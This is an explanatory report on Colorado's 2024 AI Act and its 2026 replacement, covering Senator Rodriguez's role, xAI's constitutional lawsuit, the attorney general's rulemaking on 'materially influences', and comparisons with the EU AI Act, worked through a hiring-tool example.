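# Robert Rodriguez's Colorado AI Act as a model for other AI laws

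## Where the Colorado law came from and what became of it

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), was the first broad law in the United States on AI used to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a similar opportunity. Lawmakers and lawyers discussed it as a template for other states and as an American counterpart to the European Union's AI Act. It never took effect. Colorado postponed it in 2025 and on 14 May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

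Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored both the 2024 Act and the 2026 law that replaced it. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) notes that he was also a primary sponsor of the earlier Colorado Privacy Act, on which the 2024 Act builds. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he led the effort to prevent discrimination by AI, and he said at the 2026 signing that it "was always about not hurting AI", which he called a great tool. He described the 2024 Act as "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

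Rodriguez was willing to rewrite the law almost as soon as it was signed. On 13 June 2024, four weeks after Governor Jared Polis signed it, Rodriguez joined Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in a public letter promising to "revise the new law" and to "minimize unintended consequences". Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, later quoted the letter against the state in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

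### The Connecticut bill and the lawmakers' group

Rodriguez had help designing the law. In 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data policy, brought together a bipartisan group of state legislators to exchange ideas about AI. The group grew to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired its steering committee, which included Rodriguez and legislators from Virginia, Texas, New York and several other states.

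The group alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Officially, it did not draft or endorse model legislation, but members could file their own bills. Critics later disputed how much that distinction mattered. The Forum stopped coordinating the group in February 2025.

Maroney's own bill was Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024, and Rice and colleagues write that the Colorado bill "closely follows" its framework. They note that Colorado went further in one respect, by requiring a developer to tell the attorney general if it learned from a credible report that its system had discriminated. The Future of Privacy Forum's announcement of the signing, *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credits Rodriguez and Maroney together for the consultations behind the Act. Much of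 the "Colorado model" therefore came from Connecticut, although Colorado was first to enact it.

### The basic concepts in one hiring example

Suppose a software company sells an employer a tool that scores job applications. One hundred people from each of two groups, A and B, apply. A recruiter interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off, which is 50 people from group A and 30 from group B.

The software company is the *developer*, the party that builds or substantially modifies the system, and the employer is the *deployer*, the party that uses it. Rice and colleagues compare this split to privacy law's distinction between a company that decides how to use personal data and a contractor that processes the data for it. As in privacy law, the heavier duties fall on the party that deals with the public.

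The 2024 Act defined a *consequential decision* as one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something, or on its cost or terms, in employment, education, lending and financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Choosing whom to interview bears on employment. The tool in the example only produces scores and a human sends the invitations, so whether the law covers the tool depends on how much a score must influence the decision, and the two Acts word that test differently.

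The 2024 Act was meant to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. In the example, the selection rates are 30% for group B and 50% for the other group, a ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Group B would have needed 40 interviews to reach 0.8. The gap need not be intentional. The tool may have learned to reward something less common in group B, such as an unbroken work history. The legal term for this is *disparate impact*, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group.

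A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can defend its selection method by showing that it measures what the job requires. Much therefore depends on the word "unlawful" in the definition. Rice and colleagues think the sponsor may have used it to confirm that existing civil rights law applies to AI, rather than to expand that law. They also read the definition as covering disparate impact, and Polis asked the legislature to reconsider that coverage.

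The definition of algorithmic discrimination had an exception that later mattered in court. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the text of the Act, excluded a company's use of a system to expand its pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The exception would cover an employer that used AI to advertise the job more widely among group B. It is much less clear that it would cover an employer that quietly lowered the cut-off for group B.

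### Signature, delay and federal opposition

The legislature passed the 2024 Act on 8 May, and Polis signed it with reservations on 17 May. It was to apply from 1 February 2026. Rice and colleagues thought at the time that it might become the first comprehensive AI law in force anywhere, ahead of the EU's.

Attempts to amend the law began early. The legislature set up a task force through a companion bill, and Polis formed his own working group. One failed bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of other applicable law. On 5 May 2025 Polis, Weiser, a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked the legislature to delay the law's start until January 2027. In August Weiser called the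 law "really problematic", and Polis summoned a special session, partly to repair it. Legislators agreed only to move the start date to 30 June 2026. Most of this chronology comes from xAI, which had good reason to make the law look unsupported, but the company cites dated letters and orders as evidence.

Meanwhile the federal government had turned against state AI laws. An executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force in December 2025, and a national legislative framework followed in March 2026, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) recounts. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can send government lawyers to court, and in Colorado they joined a lawsuit that a private company had filed.

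### The lawsuit

xAI, which makes the chatbot and language model Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. It brought six claims under four parts of the US Constitution. Colorado has never filed an answer to them: the court suspended the deadline, originally 12 June, before it arrived. What can be said in the 2024 Act's defense has to come from its text and from outside analysts.

xAI puts free speech first. The company argues that what Grok writes is xAI's speech, and that a duty to guard against one kind of discrimination while exempting another would force it to rebuild Grok around the state's opinions on race and diversity. The text offers a partial reply. The Act left chatbots outside its high-risk category unless somebody used them in consequential decisions, and by xAI's own account Grok fell inside because recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers to process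 applications. Seen that way, the law regulated a hiring method and left conversation alone. But the exclusion applied only to chatbots with a usage policy forbidding discriminatory or harmful content, and that is a condition about content.

On interstate commerce, xAI objects that the Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, and so governed the work of a company incorporated in Nevada and based in California, with no Colorado office. But the Act bound only those doing business in Colorado, and xAI concedes that it does business there and that Grok has many registered users in the state. The Act also limited a developer's duty to known or reasonably foreseeable risks from "intended and contracted uses", so it reached less far than the complaint suggests.

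The due process claim is that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" are too vague to obey, though each violation carries a $20,000 penalty, and that the legislature left the attorney general to define them. Defenders could point out that a company that carried out the Act's listed duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Attorney General Weiser never issued rules under the 2024 Act, so nobody knows how much rules would have clarified the terms.

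The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on 24 April because of the equal protection claim. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department argued both that the Act compelled companies to discriminate and that it permitted them to discriminate for the sake of diversity.

The hiring example shows how the compulsion is supposed to work. The employer sees 50 interviews for one group and 30 for group B, fears enforcement by the attorney general, and adjusts the scores until ten more people from group B get through. The employer has then treated applicants differently by group, even though no court has found the original gap unlawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the government as saying that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

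The Act required reasonable care, not equal numbers. Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to judge that care by circumstances and industry standards, and the Act prescribed no specific test for bias. The employer could have checked whether the score predicts good work, or dropped an input unrelated to the job. Still, the Justice Department has a point about incentives, because matching the numbers may be the easiest way for a nervous company to look careful. Its argument about permission has weaker support in the text. The diversity exception covered only expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and xAI leaves out that limit when it quotes the exception.

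No judge has ruled on any of this. The court let the Justice Department join the case on the day it asked, but only because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join equal protection cases that its attorney general certifies as important. Colorado did not oppose the request.

### What the April order did

All three parties asked for a pause instead of arguing the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted it on 27 April 2026. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from opening any enforcement action or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which the company had not yet filed. The order also covers any law replacing the 2024 Act that the legislature enacted in the same session.

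The order did not strike down the 2024 Act, find fault with it or change its start date, but in other ways it went further than a simple delay. xAI had asked for protection for itself, yet the bar on enforcement as written is not limited to xAI. Conduct during the protected period also appears to stay protected afterwards. And because only the attorney general can enforce either Act, and individuals have no right to sue under them, barring him stops enforcement altogether.

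### The replacement and its unfinished rules

When xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the Act in that year's session. Five weeks later, Polis signed the 2026 Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) attributes the new law to the governor's working group, industry pressure and the lawsuit. It also reports that the bill passed both houses by overwhelming majorities. The lawsuit can explain the new law's speed better than its content, because the state's leaders had been asking for changes since June 2024.

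The sponsors did not present the new law as a retreat from the old law's purpose. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, who sponsored it with Rodriguez, said he had once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later as James and got it. CBS News reports that Rodriguez had brought more interested parties into the talks to find a balance. The new law requires notices and explanations, and it drops the duty of reasonable care on which much of xAI's case rested. The old law is still an issue in national politics. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled it out two months after its repeal.

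The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules before 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first formal draft to 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October. A lawyer from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which wanted stronger rules, testified at a public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for narrower rules and at least twelve months to comply in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Attorney General Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding.

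Colorado's rules do not appear to be final. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) compared Colorado's regime with California's on 20 November and described California's regulations as finalized, but mentioned no final rules for Colorado. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) treats the January start as conditional on the rules being finished, whereas the attorney general's office gives the date without conditions.

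xAI's lawsuit is also still pending. The April order gave xAI 28 days to seek its injunction, counted from the "final adoption of rulemaking" for the 2024 Act "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new statute started the 28 days and expected a motion by 11 June, but none came. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, as updated on 16 November, lists nothing after April except a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October. This fits the other reading of the order, in which the 28 days begin only when the rules for the new law are final. If that is right, xAI's motion may not be due until January 2027, and the 2026 Act will almost certainly take effect while the attorney general is still barred from enforcing it.

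## Which AI systems and decisions are covered

Almost every duty in the 2024 Act depended on whether an AI system counted as "high-risk". A business using any other consumer-facing system had to do little more than tell people they were dealing with AI. The label applied regardless of how advanced the technology was, so it covered a simple scoring model that helped a landlord pick tenants but not a powerful chatbot that wrote poems.

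### The 2024 test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The definition comes nearly word for word from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It clearly covers a résumé scorer that learned from past hires, but probably not a hand-written rule that rejects anyone without a nursing license, because the rule infers nothing.

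The system also had to bear on a consequential decision about a Colorado resident in one of the eight areas in the table below. The decision had to have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person, which excluded minor choices. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) traces that wording to the EU's data protection law.

Finally, the system had to make the decision or be a "substantial factor" in it, a term the Act defined loosely. AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. Any prediction or recommendation about a person that somebody used as a basis for the decision also counted. In the hiring example, the recruiter interviews everyone above a cut-off score, so the Act plainly covered the tool. The Act would also have covered it if the recruiter read all 200 applications and used the scores only to break ties,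 because the scores could still change who got an interview.

The Act also listed 18 kinds of technology that were not high-risk, among them calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, firewalls and video games. The list had almost no effect, because each item lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither was not high-risk anyway. Presumably the drafters wanted to reassure people who worried that the Act would cover ordinary software.

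This circularity also weakens the free speech objection to the chatbot item on the list, which required a usage policy against discriminatory or harmful content. Whether a chatbot was high-risk depended on whether it played a part in a consequential decision, not on whether it had such a policy.

The Act had two exclusions without that condition. One was for systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task". The other was for systems intended to detect patterns in past decisions, such as software that identifies when a loan officer starts refusing more applicants than usual. This second exclusion applied only if the software was not intended to override a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Both exclusions have close counterparts in the EU's AI Act.

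### The EU's wider net

The EU's AI Act (2024) also sorts AI by risk, but it covers much more. Article 5 bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or intended for the uses listed in Annex III, are allowed under strict conditions. Other systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot's maker must ensure that users know it is a machine, and deepfakes must be labeled. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties regardless of how the models are used.

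Colorado's Act had counterparts to the EU AI Act's chatbot notice and to Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, but it had no list of banned practices and no duties on general-purpose models as such. A Colorado employer could have used emotion-reading software to help decide promotions, provided it took reasonable care against discrimination and met the Act's other duties. A general-purpose model came under the high-risk rules only through its use in consequential decisions. xAI says Grok was covered in this way.

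| Area | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | EU Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Enrollment and opportunities | Same | Admission, grading, placement, exam monitoring |
| Work | Employment and employment opportunities | Only where an employer-employee relationship exists or may result | Recruitment (including targeted job ads), promotion, dismissal, task allocation, monitoring |
| Finance | Financial and lending services | Same | Credit scoring, but not fraud detection |
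| Housing | Housing | Lease or purchase of a home in Colorado | Not listed |
| Insurance | Insurance | Same, with underwriting, pricing and claims spelled out | Life and health insurance only |
| Health care | Health-care services | Same | Eligibility for public health services; emergency triage |
| Government | Essential services | Essential services and public benefits | Public benefits and services |
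| Law | Legal services | Dropped | Tools that help judges research and apply the law |
| Other | None | None | Biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, elections |

Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, whereas Colorado's definition depended on what the system did "when deployed". A maker in the EU can therefore tell fairly well in advance whether its product is high-risk. In Colorado, a recruiter could turn a general chatbot into a high-risk system by screening résumés with it. BSA (2024), a software industry association, proposed edits that would have added intended purpose to Colorado's definition.

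Article 6(3) of the EU law exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Four kinds of task can qualify. Colorado's 2024 Act included two of them, narrow procedural tasks and pattern detection, and its wording on pattern detection was almost identical to the EU's. The Act left out preparatory tasks and tasks that improve work a human has already finished.

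Colorado also left out the EU's main safeguard, which is that a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate such things as someone's performance at work, health or reliability. The score in the hiring example is profiling, so an EU vendor could not use the exception. A Colorado vendor could have argued that a tool that counts each applicant's years of relevant experience performs a narrow procedural task, even if the count determined who got an interview. The EU also requires providers that rely on the exception to document their reasons, which Colorado did not.

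### How much influence is enough

According to Rice and colleagues, the hardest question for state lawmakers was how large a part AI must play in a decision before the law applies. The lowest threshold they describe covers any system that "facilitates" a decision, wording that California's privacy agency tried first and later tightened. The highest covers only systems that are a "controlling factor", a term that a 2023 California bill used without defining it. "Substantial factor", which Colorado took from Connecticut, was meant as a compromise, but neither industry nor civil rights groups supported it.

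Industry representatives argue that a low threshold covers calculators, Excel spreadsheets and scheduling tools. That argument was weak against the 2024 Act, because an ordinary spreadsheet doesn't infer anything and the time of an interview rarely has a significant effect on anyone's life. Their complaint about clarity was stronger, because an employer cannot easily prove that a score could not have changed an outcome. A cautious employer would therefore have had to treat nearly every tool that assesses applicants as high-risk.

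Civil rights groups argue that a high threshold lets a company escape the law by having a human rubber-stamp the machine's choice. New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence. It requires employers to publish a bias audit and notify candidates if they use a hiring algorithm to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so the law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors.

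Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Rice and colleagues cite these figures to support the rubber-stamp argument. But the study could not establish how many employers had broken the law, because an outsider cannot tell which employers used no algorithm and which had privately decided that theirs fell below the threshold. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

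### What the 2026 Act changed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the terms "high-risk" and "substantial factor". It covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the technology's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for instance by scoring people, ranking them or narrowing the options.

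Rice, in *SB 189*, judged that even the bill as introduced, which had only the first condition, set a higher threshold than the 2024 Act. For the recruiter who uses scores to break ties, it was enough under the 2024 Act that a score could change the result. Now the score must have affected the decision about a particular applicant, so an applicant who lost a tie can claim the law's protections, but one whom the recruiter rejected without needing the score cannot.

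The technology must also process personal data. This excludes few tools, since a tool can hardly assess applicants without data about them. The rest of the definition is wider than before because it covers technology that "uses computation" without requiring it to infer anything, so the hand-written nursing-license rule might now count. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the attorney general to confirm that such fixed "if-then" rules are not covered, as Crenshaw explains in its October comments.

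The law now excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers even if someone uses them in a consequential decision. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. A new exclusion covers tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, translate or draft material for human review. This may be a large gap, because an AI summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can lead to a rejection even if the tool produces no score.

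The exclusion for chatbots no longer includes a condition about discriminatory or harmful content. A chatbot is now excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in them. This test concerns how a chatbot is used rather than what it says, so it should be much easier to defend against a free speech claim.

The 2026 Act also excludes advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention, among other activities. The law would not cover an employer whose advertising software shows a job mostly to one group, although the EU lists targeted job advertising as high-risk. The fraud exclusion could apply when an agency stops someone's public benefits because software flagged them, though the text is open to interpretation. Rice notes that the bill as introduced also exempted insurers subject to Colorado's insurance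 regulations and most health-care organizations covered by federal privacy law, though the health-care organizations still had some notice duties.

Coverage may have grown in other respects. Rice points out that a decision now only has to "relate to" someone's access to a covered area, whereas the 2024 Act required a significant effect. Rice also notes that the new wording deals more explicitly with data-driven pricing. The pricing change is smaller than it may appear, because the 2024 Act already covered "cost or terms" and the new clause applies only if a price difference is likely to limit, delay or fundamentally alter access.

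Still, the attorney general's office seems to read the clause broadly. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes a tenant charged a $2,500 deposit because they had no rental history, when others had paid as little as $1,500 for a unit of the same size. The draft treats the deposit as an adverse outcome even though the tenant gets the apartment.

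The same draft casts doubt on Rice's view that hiring is the only employment decision the new law covers. In one of its examples, an automated system does not recommend a software developer for promotion, and her employer must send her an explanation. The statute also suggests broader coverage, since it protects employees as well as applicants and mentions compensation. The phrase "employer-employee relationship" may be there only to exclude independent contractors.

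The law firm ZwillGen observes that the Act now protects anyone evaluated for a job or other opportunity in Colorado, wherever they live, so it covers an applicant from Kansas for a job in Denver. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the law has no revenue threshold, so it applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

### The attorney general's definition

The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify "materially influence". In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards. Under both, the department would presume material influence if a system scored or ranked the person, the decision-maker saw the output before deciding, and the decision matched that output. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence.

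The standards require different evidence. Suppose a recruiter reads an application in full, sees a low score and rejects the applicant. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The employer would need to show a judgment independent of the score, for example one that the recruiter wrote down before seeing it. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor". The employer could avoid coverage by showing that the recruiter had reviewed other substantial information that supported the result, understood the subject and had authority to decide. The employer would not have to show that the score had no effect on how the recruiter read the application.

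Crenshaw welcomed the adoption of Standard 2 in the October draft. The phrase "substantial factor" has thus returned to Colorado law-making with a very different meaning. In the 2024 Act it covered anything capable of altering an outcome, but in the draft rules it can exempt a score that other evidence significantly outweighed. The test is still stricter than New York City's in one respect. The draft assumes that the law covers one of the August examples, in which a score counts equally with interviewers' marks, while New York's rules would not cover it.

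Standard 2 is hard to reconcile with the statute. "De minimis" ordinarily means trivial, and a factor can be more than trivial but well short of substantial. Even CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, read the statute that way. It complained in July that "non-de minimis" was a significantly lower threshold than California's and asked the department to raise it by rule. The legislature authorized presumptions and "objective indicators", but a court might doubt that this includes raising the threshold.

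Business groups also object to the presumption itself. Crenshaw argues that it confuses correlation with causation, because a well-trained reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree for separate reasons. They do often agree this way, and the rule would catch many such cases at first. But the employer holds the records of how it decided, and without a presumption the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

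Consumer groups see the opposite danger. EPIC, the privacy organization that testified in October, called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Its complaint was about the rules generally, but Standard 2 illustrates it. An employer could keep showing recruiters the scores and owe applicants no notice or explanation under the Act, as long as it could document that the recruiters also read the files.

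## What companies must do and what affected people can demand

The 2024 Act required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care. In the hiring example, the employer might have breached that duty if it saw the gap between the two groups and did nothing, though the gap would not by itself have been a breach.

A company that completed the tasks listed in the Act was only presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could still prove otherwise, for example by showing that an employer completed all its paperwork while knowing that its tool gave people lower scores for being over 50.

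### How the duties fit together

The software company, as the developer, first had to give the employer documentation describing the kind of data it had trained the tool on, the tool's known limitations, how it had tested for bias and how a person should monitor the tool in use. The employer then had to write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance and discrimination risks, and the steps it had taken against those risks. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It also had to check once a year that the tool was not causing discrimination.

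All of this was part of a wider risk management program, which had to be reasonable given the employer's size and a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The employer usually cannot see the vendor's training data, and the vendor usually cannot see whom the employer rejects. If the vendor warns in its documents that the tool marks down career breaks, the employer can check whether this explains group B's lower scores. But the vendor could withhold trade secrets. Rice and colleagues say civil society groups opposed this as a potential loophole. The 2026 Act requires the vendor to tell the employer when it has withheld something, which the 2024 Act did not.

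Employers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessment if they used the tool as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer. They still owed the duty of care and had to respect applicants' rights. Maroney, the Connecticut senator, defended the same exemption in his own bill, arguing that small businesses have few resources and often buy ready-made tools. Rice and colleagues, however, point to the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using ready-made AI without adequate testing or monitoring.

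### Polis's objections and the question of cost

In his signing letter, Governor Polis urged the legislature to refocus the law on intentional discrimination. Civil rights advocates reply that intent is a poor test for software. A model trained on past hires has no intent, and its vendor may never have compared scores across groups. If only intent counted, the vendor would be safer not checking. Rice and colleagues reported in 2024 that federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates all considered disparate impact a necessary part of preventing AI discrimination. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

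Polis's objection was weak on employment, because the Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact in hiring since 1971 and the Act covered only "unlawful" discrimination. His objection was stronger in areas such as health care, where the law is less settled on when an unintended effect is illegal.

Polis also worried about the effect on competition and Colorado's innovation economy. His concern has a basis in the text, because the small-business exemption covered only deployers. A three-person start-up selling a hiring tool owed its customers the same documentation as a large vendor.

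Nobody has measured what compliance with the 2024 Act cost, because no company ever had to comply. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those forecasts were for an earlier draft with different duties, so they are of little use for estimating costs in Colorado.

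The 2026 Act has the same gap. Crenshaw complains that the Colorado attorney general's office has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The office points out that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication.

### Incident reports, bias tests and the company's defense

A developer had 90 days to notify the attorney general and all known deployers if its own testing, or a credible report from a deployer, indicated that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that discovered such discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

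A developer had to report a problem only after finding it or hearing about it from a deployer. Industry overlooked this when it objected that developers are badly placed to discover what their customers' systems do. Rice and colleagues make a separate complaint, that it may be hard to tell bias against one person from an illegal pattern.

A more serious problem is that the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only unlawful discrimination, so reporting an incident came close to admitting illegal conduct. The Act exempted impact assessments and developers' documentation from public-records requests but did not expressly exempt incident reports. This might have discouraged a cautious company from looking hard for discrimination.

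The Act tried to reward companies for looking for their own violations. A company sued by the attorney general could defend itself by proving that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The drafting was inconsistent, because either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, was enough for the risk management program, but the main version of the defense required both.

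Advocates, by contrast, objected that companies could choose their own bias tests. In the hiring example, suppose the employer offers jobs to 10 of the 50 people it interviews from group A and 6 of the 30 from group B. Both groups then have a 20% success rate at interview, so an employer that tested only this stage could report no disparity, even though the tool had passed far fewer people from group B. But Rice and colleagues note that when New York City prescribed specific audits, critics said its metrics were undeveloped or inappropriate. Colorado's flexibility avoided locking in a bad test, but it left the attorney general to notice when a company had chosen a test that favored it.

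### The EU's product-safety rules

The EU AI Act treats a hiring tool much as EU law treats a lift or a medical device, requiring the maker to show that the product is sound before selling it. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider, roughly equivalent to Colorado's developer, to manage risks, check its data for errors and bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. The provider must also supply instructions, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. Article 43 then requires an assessment of whether the system meets these rules. The provider of a hiring tool does this conformity assessment itself, which makes it less of a barrier. Outside bodies are involved mainly with biometric systems and regulated products.

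Colorado's 2024 Act required no check before sale and covered only discrimination. If the scoring tool rejected strong applicants from both groups at random, the vendor would probably have breached the EU's accuracy requirement, but it would not have breached Colorado's duty of care, because the tool did not disfavor anyone based on a protected characteristic.

Colorado also required more of the employer than the EU law does. Under Article 26 of the EU law, an employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs and tell workers and applicants about it. But an ordinary private employer does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems.

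No company has to meet the EU's high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Colorado's replacement law will take effect first if the state keeps to its January 2027 date.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

Under the 2024 Act, the employer had to tell the 70 people in group B whom the recruiter never interviewed that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for and how to contact the company. It had to give this notice before the decision and mention any right to opt out of profiling under the Colorado Privacy Act. These applicants had no such right because that law excludes people applying for jobs. The 2026 Act still requires notice, but the employer can give it through a prominent link near the application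 form.

After the rejection, the 2024 Act entitled her to the principal reasons, including how much the AI contributed, what data it used and where that data came from. The Act set no deadline. The 2026 Act gives the employer 30 days but requires only a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it. She gets the tool's name, its developer and the sources of her data only if she asks. Article 86 of the EU law entitles her, also on request, to an explanation of the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision".

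The 2024 Act let an applicant correct wrong data about her. The 2026 Act does too, but it explicitly excludes opinions, predictions and scores. If an AI tool recorded two years of experience when she has twelve, she can have the number fixed. She can't demand a new score if the tool recorded her experience correctly and still scored her low, but she can ask for a person to reconsider.

The 2024 Act required an appeal with human review if "technically feasible". Human review is nearly always feasible in that sense, since a recruiter can read a résumé. The 2026 Act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 120 rejected applicants could hardly refuse under that standard, but one with 50,000 might. But the 2026 Act defines the review much better. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence,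 and must not default to the system's output. Under the 2024 Act, it might have been enough for a manager to glance at the score and confirm it.

### What the 2026 Act removed and added

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | Existing discrimination law only | Bias checks on data, among wider safety duties |
| Check before sale | None | None | Conformity assessment |
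| Impact assessment | Most deployers, yearly | None | Some deployers, before first use |
| Incident reports | Within 90 days | None | Serious incidents, generally within 15 days |
| Explanation | Principal reasons | Decision and AI's role, within 30 days | AI's role and main elements, on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Oversight while the system is in use, but no right of appeal |
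| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching high-risk duties |

Rice describes what remains as "limited transparency". The new law drops the duty of care, the risk program, the impact assessment, the incident reports and the public statements about high-risk systems. It also drops the exemption for small deployers, so a 20-person company that under the old law had few duties besides the notices and appeals now has much the same duties as a large one. Some industries get special treatment. Lenders can combine the new notice with the one that federal credit law already requires, and most health-care organizations are exempt except when they make employment decisions or assess patients for financial assistance.

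The 2026 Act's main addition is a rule on who pays when an AI-assisted decision breaks Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The Act confirms that both the developer and the deployer can be liable, and requires courts to divide fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault because its tool penalized career breaks, the vendor owes $70,000. The vendor generally cannot use its contract to make the employer cover that sum, because the Act voids such clauses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

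These provisions may change vendors' behavior more than the old paperwork would have, because a vendor that cannot pass on the cost of discrimination has a reason to test for it. But they help only after someone has sued and won, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the tool treated other applicants. The 2024 Act's yearly reviews would have produced evidence of this, though applicants might not have been able to see it.

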